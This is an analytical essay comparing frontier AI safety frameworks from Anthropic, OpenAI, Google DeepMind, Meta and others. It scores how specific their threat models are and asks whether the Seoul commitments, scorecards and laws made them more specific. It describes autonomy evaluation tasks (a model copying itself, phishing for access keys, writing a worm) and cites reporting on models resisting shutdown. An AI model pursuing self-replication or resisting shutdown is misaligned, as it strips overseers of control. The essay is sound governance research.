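# Outside pressures on frontier AI safety frameworks and the specificity of their threat models

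## Safety frameworks, threat models and the question of cause

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains which severe harms it tests for and what it will do if a model becomes able to cause them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a document. The harms they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

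Four outside pressures have acted on frontier AI safety frameworks: the voluntary commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the scorecards that outside organisations publish, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 53, a California transparency law of 2025. Each gave developers a reason to explain how a model could lead to disaster. It is hard to establish whether any of them led to more specific explanations, because developers revise their frameworks often and for many reasons, and a framework can be specific about one thing while staying vague about everything else.

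### From threat model to safeguard

Frameworks are built around conditional promises, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, calls "if-then commitments". If a model reaches a level of ability that the developer has defined in advance, known as a capability threshold, the developer takes a specified step. The step may be tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy), limits on what users can get from the model, or a halt. METR found safeguards on release in all twelve frameworks, capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

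A threat model provides the justification that a threshold needs. It describes how an AI model could lead to a severe harm, including who or what causes the harm, by what route and with what result. In framework text quoted by METR, Google DeepMind says it identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them.

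The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers formed, describes the procedure for cyberattacks in more detail. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to begin with the worst plausible outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and to list the steps an attacker must complete to cause them. Some steps are bottlenecks, where most would-be attackers fail for lack of skill, time or money. A model that removes a bottleneck changes who can carry out the attack, so the threshold belongs there.

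The developer bases the test on the threshold. It may run "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model tries to solve prepared hacking problems in an isolated environment, or place the model in a simulated network and see how far it gets. Neither reproduces a real attack, because the exercises give the model an explicit goal and the simulated networks have no defenders. The safeguard targets the same bottleneck. For instance, the model may refuse to help with a certain class of vulnerability, or the developer may monitor requests about it more closely.

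In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical threshold requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had reached this threshold, but being unable to rule it out was enough for the company to make an announcement.

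Specialists use the term "threat modelling" more strictly than developers do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as building scenarios that link a source of danger to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They treat threat modelling as the branch that deals with an adversary who intends harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the same distinction, because some AI risks involve no clear attacker. Developers mostly ignore this distinction. Magic, a coding company, lists an AI system's ability to replicate itself among its "threat models". The broad usage is the more practical one for comparing published frameworks.

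### Seven elements and a worked example

Two lists from the literature show what a complete threat model contains. The Frontier Model Forum wants a detailed cyber scenario to specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build scenarios from an actor, a target and a type of attack, then add estimates of frequency, probability and damage. Merging the two, and adding the test that ties the scenario to a real evaluation, gives seven elements that a text may state:

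- **Actor:** who or what causes the harm, and with what skill and resources. This can be the AI model itself.
- **Model capability:** what the model must be able to do.
- **Route:** the steps that lead from the capability to the harm.
- **Target:** the people, systems or institutions that suffer it.
- **Size of harm:** deaths, money or some other measure.
- **Test:** the evaluation that would detect the capability.
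- **Likelihood:** how probable or how frequent the whole sequence is.

The least specific way for a framework to cover cyberattacks is to list "offensive cyber operations" among the risks the developer monitors. This gives only one element of a threat model, the capability, and describes it very loosely.

Written as a threshold, the same concern might read: "The model gives a person with little training in hacking significant help in breaking into well-defended corporate networks." This version names an actor, a capability and a target, but it doesn't specify how the break-in proceeds, how much damage it does, what the developer would measure or how often anyone would try.

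A full scenario fills those gaps by including all seven elements, as in this example with invented figures. A criminal gang with ordinary skills and no state backing uses a model that can find unknown flaws in common software and write code to exploit them. The gang enters the network of a company that processes payments for hospitals, spreads from machine to machine, gains administrator rights, copies the records and locks the systems for ransom. The attack causes $1 billion in damage. To detect the capability, the developer puts the model in a simulated, fully patched network of the same kind and counts how often it completes the whole attack without help. Twenty such gangs exist, each tries twice a year, and one attempt in 200 succeeds.

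Likelihood is the most demanding of the seven, because it is really several estimates. Murray and colleagues calculate the risk from deliberate misuse as a product:

number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

They estimate the risk first for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, then for a world with the model. In the hypothetical case, the starting figure is 20 × 2 × 0.005 × $1 billion, or $200 million a year. If the model draws in ten more gangs, doubles the pace of attempts and doubles the chance of success, the figure becomes 30 × 4 × 0.01 × $1 billion, or $1.2 billion a year. The risk grows sixfold, but the higher chance of success accounts for only a factor of two. A capability test that measures whether a model can complete an attack would miss the effect of more gangs and more frequent attempts. This is why Touzet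 and colleagues insist that capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself.

Real frameworks are rarely this specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve for SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, and found concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways only in those of Meta and xAI. None of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for its scenarios. Meta's first cyber scenario is a fully automated attack on a corporate network with up-to-date protections. Meta lists the techniques in the chain, from infiltration to data theft, and identifies the enabling capability as solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional's level. The scenario therefore includes four of the elements listed above: capability, route, target and, more or less, a test. Meta gives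 the attacker's goals as ransom and the theft of trade secrets, but doesn't specify the actor, the size of the harm or the likelihood.

Counting elements is only half of the measure, because two texts can state the same element with very different precision. Among the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in January 2026, Amazon's refers to a "moderately skilled actor", which it explains as, for example, someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. Google DeepMind's refers to "sufficient uplift" with "high impact" attacks and harm at "severe scale". Uplift is the help a model gives someone beyond what other available tools provide. The Forum concedes that when a threshold describes uplift with adjectives such as "significant" or "meaningful", each developer has to decide for itself when a model has crossed it.

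### Why more detail is not always better

No evaluation result can contradict a vague threat model. If the concern is "cyber risk", a developer can run almost any evaluation, get almost any score and say the risk is under control. A detailed threat model fixes this and, as Murray and colleagues point out, also helps engineers in practical ways. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer than broad ones, and developers can match a single step to a single benchmark. Developers can also see which steps everything depends on, so they know where to put safeguards.

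But the same paper gives reasons to stop short of maximum detail. An expert who estimates whether a state-backed group would get into a network draws on everything they know about how such groups get in. If the expert is asked about only one method, the estimate leaves out the others. If the question is split further, several experts may each imagine a different mechanism, so their combined answers describe no attack that could actually happen.

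Using ordinary classifications of attackers, targets and attack types, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations for cyber alone, and the hospital-payments scenario is one of them. A developer that built its evaluation around that scenario would simulate the payments network, train the model to refuse requests about the relevant software, and get a reassuring result, even though the model might still be able to help someone sabotage a power grid.

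Frameworks can also narrow a threat model one element at a time. The Frontier Model Forum observes that cyber thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the highly skilled, well-funded groups that could do the most damage. Naming a specific test also causes problems, because models learn published benchmarks from their training data or reach the top of the scale, after which the score no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a merely capable one.

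Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that AI is moving too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe, but acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. The speed of change is a fair reason not to fix the tests years ahead, but a weaker reason to leave out the actor, the route or the size of the harm, which change more slowly than benchmarks do. Several moderately detailed scenarios for each domain, revised as attackers change their methods, would probably serve better than one exhaustive scenario. A higher count of elements shows that a framework has become more specific, but it doesn't show that anyone is safer.

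### Four tests of cause

If a framework gains two elements in the year after a new law, the law may have caused the change. The developer may instead have learned something, copied a rival or had a model that made the change necessary. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish these explanations, but each can mislead.

Timing is the easiest evidence of cause to check. A revision that soon follows a pressure may be an effect of it. An earlier revision could be one too, because lawmakers circulate drafts for months and a developer that expects a rule may revise its framework before the rule is final. A revision can also follow a pressure by coincidence. Anthropic's change log for 2026 lists five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, with no gap longer than 43 days. Any law, summit or scorecard that arrived in those months would have been within about six weeks of an Anthropic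 revision, so timing proves very little for a company that revises this often.

Shared wording is stronger evidence, particularly when the phrase is unusual. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google added a risk category called "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. The European code uses the same phrase for one of its four main risks. The two drafting teams could have chosen it independently, but a shared source seems more likely.

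However, regulators can also borrow wording from developers. When METR first compared frameworks in August 2024, every one it studied already had capability thresholds. The European and Californian texts that ask for thresholds or tiers came a year later, so a tiered framework published today may not have been influenced by either. Developers also help to draft rules, and can appear to borrow wording that they supplied. Scorecards raise a similar problem. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI then ranked that framework third of twelve. If G42's text resembles SaferAI's criteria, direct collaboration explains the resemblance at least as well as pressure from a public score does.

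Outside pressure can also add a risk category to a framework without adding a usable threshold for it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations, and the framework took its harmful manipulation category from those obligations. It sets out three tiers with examples for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

**The developer's stated reasons** are the most direct evidence of cause, where they exist. OpenAI names the laws that its compliance document is meant to satisfy. Anthropic explained in July 2026 that it had revised its threshold for automated research "to better track the threat model of concern", a reason unrelated to outside pressure. But companies choose what to disclose, and have an interest in presenting a forced change as their own idea or a retreat as an improvement. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote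 that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions in its September 2025 revision, but Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions and found the new definitions less precise. The old text had two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, while the new one had a single general definition. They also found changes that xAI did not clearly justify. *Silent Revision* (2026) extends this check to every public version of the twelve frameworks, comparing each with the developer's own account of what changed.

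Comparing developers exposed to a pressure with developers that are not comes closest to an experiment. If exposed companies go from three elements to five while unexposed companies go from three to four, the pressure accounts for at most one added element, because the other would have appeared anyway. Unexposed companies are hard to find, since nearly every leading developer sells in both California and Europe. Companies also read each other's frameworks, so a change that a law forces on one may spread to others outside the law's reach, and the comparison will then understate the law's effect. With voluntary commitments, the comparison may overstate the effect, since the companies that sign may be those that already planned to write a framework. Signing also did not guarantee that a company would publish one. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including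 Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had published no framework by the time of their study.

Some companies keep two documents, which provides a partial substitute. Anthropic uses separate compliance frameworks for legal requirements that go beyond its voluntary policy, and OpenAI maintains its Preparedness Framework alongside its compliance document. An element that appears only in the compliance document is probably there because of the law. However, the two documents are not independent, since the upper two cyber tiers in OpenAI's compliance document repeat, almost word for word, the High and Critical thresholds that the company had already written for itself.

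## The first frameworks, 2023 to May 2024

Showing that a law or a summit made frameworks more specific requires a baseline from before it. METR found that only three of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already released detailed policies. All three have since replaced those first versions. Anthropic did so in October 2024, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1.

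The biological and cyber entries are the easiest to compare, because all three companies covered both. An element of a threat model counts if the company gives it in the entry, in the rationale beside it, or in a definition that applies to the whole framework. It counts as loose if the company gives only a general description, an adjective such as "severe", or a test with no pass mark. Some of these judgements are close, and another reader could reach a total that differs by one.

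### Anthropic's single threshold for misuse

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. Much stronger security and release safeguards begin at level 3.

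Anthropic's policy covers biology and cyberattacks under a single definition of misuse, with no separate threshold for either. A model meets the definition if access to it "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", compared with what search engines and textbooks already offer. Anthropic defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. It expects the extra risk to come first from non-state attackers, such as terrorists and hacker groups, and excludes the ten or so groups with state-level resources. The blog post announcing the policy (Anthropic, 2023) also mentioned state actors who might build bioweapons, so the threshold covers fewer actors than the company was worried about.

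Anthropic therefore specifies the actor, the size of the harm and, loosely, the capability for each domain. It defines the capability by its effect on risk, so a reader can't tell whether the model would have to design a pathogen, troubleshoot a laboratory protocol or find a flaw in software.

Anthropic knew that its framework lacked detailed threat models. An appendix describes a precise threat model as one that defines "which actors, with what goals, might try to execute what type of attack", along with the vulnerabilities, methods, targets, likelihood and consequences. The company planned to use each threat model to identify dangerous capabilities, then design tests for them. The plan covers all seven elements. Anthropic had begun with biology, where it was consulting biosecurity experts, but it chose not to publish the first results and offered to share what was "useful and safe" with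 relevant parties. Some of the missing detail may therefore have existed in private, and any added detail in a later version may reflect a change in what Anthropic was willing to publish rather than in its view of the threat.

The policy is far more specific about autonomy, the other route to level 3. Anthropic lists five sample tasks that test whether a model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. One is to set up a fake version of Anthropic's service at a misspelled web address and collect the access keys of customers who mistype. Another is to write a worm that spreads to poorly secured machines. A model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten tries, and it reaches the threshold if it passes half the tasks. Anthropic calls the tasks placeholders, but an outsider could run something close to them, which nobody could do for the biological or cyber misuse threshold.

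### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18. It divides each risk category into four levels, from Low to Critical, and gives a reason for each. OpenAI would not release a model still rated High after safeguards, or continue developing one still rated Critical.

OpenAI's framework groups biological threats with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. A model rates High if it helps an expert develop a novel threat, or if it enables "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a threat at all. OpenAI's example of basic training is an introductory undergraduate biology course. A model rates Critical if it enables people without that training to do so. Critical also covers a new pathogen comparable to the most dangerous class on the US government's list, which OpenAI says could cause millions of deaths. OpenAI mentions kinds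 of help, such as practical know-how, supplier information and plans for distribution, but doesn't connect them into an attack or specify a target.

OpenAI's cyber entry is the most detailed in any of the three frameworks. A model rates High if it can develop "high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention", or if it can carry out a whole operation from a detailed strategy. OpenAI lists the stages of such an operation, including turning a known flaw into an attack, moving through a network, finding valuable information and staying undetected. For the Critical level, it names military and industrial systems as possible targets. OpenAI describes the actor less precisely than in biology, saying only that "actors of many skill levels" could use such exploits.

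OpenAI also sketches some tests. In one, biologists with doctorates and undergraduates with some biology coursework would write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT. In another, cybersecurity professionals would look for bugs in badly configured web servers with and without GPT's help. OpenAI calls its thresholds "speculative", and the results in these sketches are placeholders such as "X%", so a reader can't tell which result would trigger a safeguard.

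The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, but found it very vague in places and thought the Critical thresholds too high. These faults are separate, because OpenAI could have filled in every "X%" and still set the thresholds too high. Models have since reached some of the thresholds. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that ChatGPT Agent was rated High for biological risk in July 2025, under a later version of the framework. By December, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High for cybersecurity risk.

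### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on May 17, 2024. It set two thresholds for biology and two for cyber, called them critical capability levels, and gave a short rationale for each.

The first biological threshold is a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". The second concerns an expert, with a doctorate or more, who develops novel ones. The rationale for the first is that many biological threats are beyond non-experts, who don't know how to acquire and misuse them, and that a model could fill this gap with attack strategies or detailed instructions. This describes part of the route to an attack but stops well before the attack itself. Google DeepMind describes the size of the harm only in phrases such as "severe harm" and "an incident of high severity".

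One cyber threshold is a model that can fully automate opportunistic attacks on "organizations with a limited security posture". The other is a model that enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure. Both thresholds include a type of target. To explain how amateurs could carry out such attacks, the company says that models could help them past "difficult steps", but does not list them.

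Google DeepMind had no tests to show yet, but it planned to design "early warning evaluations" that would flag a model before it reached a threshold, and to put the framework into operation by early 2025. Its list of future work begins with "greater precision in risk modeling". A more detailed threat model in a later version could therefore result from the company's own plan rather than from regulatory pressure.

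| Element | Anthropic, both domains | OpenAI, biological | OpenAI, cyber | Google DeepMind, biological | Google DeepMind, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Non-state attackers | People with basic training; experts | Loose | Non-experts; experts | Amateurs |
| Model capability | Loose | Enables known or novel threats | Develops exploits or runs an operation unaided | Enables known or novel threats | Automates simple attacks; enables severe ones |
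| Route | None | Loose | Stages of an operation | Loose | Loose |
| Target | None | None | Hardened, military and industrial systems | None | Poorly secured organisations; critical infrastructure |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Millions of deaths (Critical) | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Loose | Loose |
| Test | None | Loose | Loose | None | None |
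| Likelihood | None | None | None | None | None |
| **Total (of which loose)** | **3 (1)** | **5 (2)** | **6 (2)** | **4 (2)** | **5 (2)** |

OpenAI's count of six elements for cyber somewhat overstates how specific its threat model is, because the elements are scattered across a definition, a rationale, a footnote and a sample scorecard, and OpenAI never joins them into one scenario. Meta's later account of an attack on a corporate network has only four elements, but they all describe the same attack, which makes it more useful to someone designing a test. Anthropic has the lowest total but gives the most precise figures for the size of the harm. None of the three companies estimated how likely these harms were.

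### ARC Evals and the Bletchley request

Outsiders influenced even these first versions. The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from ARC Evals (later METR), then the evaluations team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the approach that inspired its own. ARC Evals published its proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), on September 26, a week after Anthropic's policy appeared, so publication dates alone would wrongly suggest that Anthropic influenced ARC Evals.

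ARC Evals said a good policy should cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Under limits, a developer should say "which specific observations about dangerous capabilities" would show that it was unsafe to continue building larger models. ARC Evals was asking for tests, and did not ask developers to publish who might cause harm, how they might do it or how likely it was. Its own biology example did include an actor and a route, describing a model that walks would-be terrorists through laboratory protocols and so makes widely available the expertise that once limited such attacks.

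Anthropic's policy has the same emphasis. Its most detailed tests are for autonomy, the area where Anthropic singled out ARC Evals' help. Direct collaboration with ARC Evals is the most likely explanation for this emphasis, which appeared before any of the four pressures existed.

In September 2023 Britain's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* announced replies from six companies on October 27. A later ministerial statement to Parliament named seven: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Outside researchers soon scored the replies.

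Alongside the replies, the UK government published its own list of good practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The first of its nine processes is "responsible capability scaling", which closely resembles the ARC Evals proposal. Developers should set risk thresholds in advance and tie each one to "specific, testable observations", so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. None of the three frameworks met that standard for biology or cyber. Neither did the government's own example, a system that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud". The government also conceded that the science of evaluation was too young to produce observations that would reliably catch every risk, and it stressed that adopting the list was voluntary.

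A minister told the House of Commons that the government had "secured the publication" of the companies' policies, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). That claim is fair for the companies' replies to the request, but the evidence that the request produced the frameworks is weaker.

Anthropic's reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, is ambiguous about whether the government's advocacy led the company to publish its policy. It welcomes the advocacy, agrees that such a protocol is key, and continues: "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" could mean the advocacy or Anthropic's own belief. The policy itself mentions both ARC Evals and emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. But it is more than twenty pages long and has worked-out tests, so it is unlikely to have started with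 a request made the same month.

OpenAI used its reply to announce a new Preparedness team, which would track cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, persuasion, and autonomous replication. The December framework has nearly the same four categories. The request may have led OpenAI to publish the list two months early, but OpenAI did not publish the thresholds until the framework came out. In the framework, OpenAI cited other organisations' responsible scaling policies and described the document as one more way of meeting the voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023, when the White House gathered pledges from AI companies.

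A comparison of the seven companies also counts against a strong effect. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft answered the same request, and none of them had published a detailed framework by the Seoul summit seven months later. Asking was evidently enough for a government to get companies to describe their safety practices, but only developers that already wanted thresholds seem to have set them.

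### Google DeepMind and the Seoul summit

Google DeepMind released its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened. If the company wrote the framework for the summit, it is an early effect of the Seoul commitments and doesn't belong in the baseline.

Google DeepMind itself linked its framework to the AI Seoul Summit. On May 20, the company's *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024) called for shared approaches to risk management and said that Google DeepMind had introduced the framework "to contribute to these discussions". Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* also reported that the company would discuss it in Seoul. In *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, suggested that the company "maybe" rushed the document out before the summit.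 He also said he had heard that its safety team had better and more detailed plans.

Google DeepMind's framework shows some signs of haste. It describes several levels of security and deployment safeguards but doesn't say which capability threshold requires which level. A commenter on *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* says they had sent advice to a senior member of staff two weeks earlier. Their first point was that the framework should make clear how its commitments applied to models used inside the company. The published version was unclear enough on this that a staff member had to explain it afterwards. The advice may have come too late, or the company may not have thought it important. The company also called its framework "exploratory", so one would expect it to be unfinished even without haste.

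But the work had begun long before. In its October 2023 reply to the British request, Google DeepMind (2023) said a cross-functional team was already exploring safety frameworks for frontier models and considering a range of risk categories, with recommended safeguards for each. The company was also developing tests in biosecurity, cybersecurity, autonomous replication and persuasion. The 2024 framework included the first three as domains, left out persuasion and added the automation of AI research. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a forum post that reproduces the announcement, traces the framework to the company's research on testing for critical capabilities.

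The sources that Google DeepMind credits are further evidence of this. A footnote in its framework cites the British paper, the ARC Evals proposal, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework, and the acknowledgements thank METR for its expertise. Neither mentions Seoul. That October, the company's safety researchers described the framework as broadly similar to Anthropic's and OpenAI's (Google DeepMind, 2024).

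The Seoul summit most likely influenced when Google DeepMind published its framework but had little effect on the framework's threat models. Google DeepMind may have seen a draft of the Seoul text, but it had little reason to rely on that draft for capability thresholds, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs months earlier. The four biological and five cyber elements in the framework's first version therefore belong in the baseline, and only later changes can be attributed to the Seoul commitments. The British government is more likely to have had some influence on the framework, through the Bletchley request and a paper that Google DeepMind cites.

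## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks of 2024 and early 2025

On May 21, 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. Thirteen of them did not yet have one. There is good evidence that the commitments increased the number of frameworks, but much weaker evidence that they made the threat models in those frameworks more specific, partly because the text of the commitments requires so little detail.

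### What the companies promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered clauses. Under Clause I, companies will assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, the context in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

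Clause II, on thresholds, has the most bearing on threat models. Companies will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and will check whether a model has crossed one or come close. They should seek input from trusted actors, such as their home governments, explain how they decided on the thresholds, and give "specific examples of situations where the models or systems would pose intolerable risk".

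To explain a threshold, a company has to describe at least part of the path from a capability to a harm. A specific example of an intolerable situation could include an actor, a route, a target and a size of harm. But the clause doesn't list any of these, so one sentence about a terrorist who uses the model to make a nerve agent would probably be enough. The wording is also weaker for explanations and examples, which "should" accompany thresholds, than for the thresholds themselves, which companies "will" set. A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which implies some kind of test. Companies may define thresholds by estimates of risk, which could include likelihood, but they may instead use capabilities, safeguards or deployment context.

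Under clause III, companies explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights. Under clause IV, they set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk back below it. They also promise to keep improving their methods (clause V) and to assign roles, responsibilities and resources to carry out these commitments (clause VI).

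Under the transparency clauses, VII and VIII, companies will publish how they implement the commitments and explain what part outsiders play in assessing risk. They may hold back details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share these with trusted actors such as their home governments. A company can therefore have a detailed threat model, publish a vague one and still comply. The clauses don't specify which details should go to whom. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) is about that question.

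The commitments don't name any harm that a framework must cover. They don't mention biological weapons, and they mention cybersecurity only as protection for the companies' own models. Each company decides which risks are severe and sets the threshold at which they become intolerable. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU declared that they would also work on thresholds, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) described an ambition to develop proposals before the Paris summit.

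The Seoul commitments include no penalties and name nobody to judge whether a company has complied. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. For *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". There was already reason to doubt that voluntary commitments were enough. According to a Politico report cited in the article, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release had not yet done so.

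### Who published a framework

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. The table shows their status in December 2025, based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of frameworks.

| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| First framework or draft by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI (draft) |
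| Related document, but no framework for severe risks from frontier models | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing published | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarised the governance practices it already had, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The number of companies with published frameworks seems to have stopped growing after March 2025. METR still counted twelve in December, and *Silent Revision*, a 2026 study of how frameworks have changed, also covers twelve. Companies that already had frameworks kept revising them. Microsoft issued a new version in February 2026, Meta has replaced its first framework, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) dates that company's latest version to April 17, 2026.

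The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. Meta's framework is dated February 3, 2025, Google DeepMind's second version is dated February 4, and Microsoft's is dated February 8. xAI's draft is dated February 10, the day the Paris summit opened. Several companies also credited the commitments. The opening section of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) states that the framework "has its genesis" in them. Meta described its framework as in line with the commitments, and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) contains a similar statement. Microsoft's framework shares its title with OpenAI's later compliance document.

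Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had answered the earlier British request without publishing a detailed framework. At Seoul they promised a particular kind of document by a particular date, and all three published one within nine months, in the same week. They might eventually have written frameworks without the promise, since three competitors already had them, but probably not all at the same time.

The commitments were far from enough to make every signatory publish a framework, though. Of the thirteen original signatories that had no framework when they signed, seven had published one by March 2025, counting xAI's draft. All twelve companies that have published frameworks are signatories, but this may be partly because companies already willing to publish were more likely to sign.

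Some published frameworks also fell short of the commitments. In March 2025, METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Only seven of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting development, even though clause IV commits companies not to develop a model whose risks they cannot keep below the threshold. By December, METR had added Nvidia's framework to those seven, for a total of eight.

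xAI attracted the most direct criticism. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the company's draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development". According to *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025), the group also found that the draft failed to explain how xAI would identify and implement safeguards, which is what clause III requires. The draft had promised a revised version, and xAI (2025) published one on August 20, six months after the Paris summit.

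### Meta's outcomes-led framework

Most developers begin with a dangerous capability, but Meta (2025) begins with six catastrophic outcomes and works backwards. Three of the outcomes involve cyberattacks or fraud, and three involve chemical or biological weapons. Meta reasons that capabilities will change as AI develops, while the outcomes it wants to prevent "tend to be more enduring". *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) calls thresholds of this type outcome-based.

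One of Meta's biological outcomes is that people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact. Meta considers what would have to happen first and describes two threat scenarios. In one, a small cell acquires the scientific and practical ability to succeed at complex biological or chemical work. In the other, a small cell can consistently carry out the relevant laboratory protocols. Meta lists examples of the "enabling capabilities" a model would need for each scenario. For the laboratory scenario, the examples are reproducing complete protocols and interpreting scientific data such as images.

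Meta tests in the opposite direction, first checking whether a model has the enabling capabilities. If it doesn't, training continues, but if it does, Meta tests whether the model could enable the whole scenario. Meta may also run an uplift study, which compares people who use the model with a control group limited to existing resources. If the model gives no significant help with any scenario, Meta rates it Moderate and can release it. If it gives significant help, Meta rates it High and keeps it inside the company. If it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta rates it Critical and stops development.

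Each scenario covers only part of the path to catastrophe, but Meta tries to choose an essential part. If a model cannot get an attacker through that part, Meta concludes that the model cannot bring about the catastrophe, and so does not have to simulate a complete attack. This conclusion is sound only if attackers have no way around the part Meta tested. For example, someone who bribes an employee for a password may not need a model that can break into a fully patched network, but could still use a model without that ability to find and steal the company's most valuable files.

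The Critical threshold has two further weaknesses. The first is the word "uniquely", which the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) criticised as a subtle way to narrow the definition. According to Meta's glossary, a model reaches the threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this would exclude any model with an equally capable rival. The second, similar weakness is that the control group in Meta's uplift studies may use existing AI models. If each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, none may show significant uplift, even if together they make an attack far easier.

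Meta can also respond to a crossed threshold by changing the threshold. When a model appears to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds a new scenario to the framework, and the model can move down to High. This is sensible if the original scenario was too easy, but it means the company would be revising its threat model while the existing one was holding up development.

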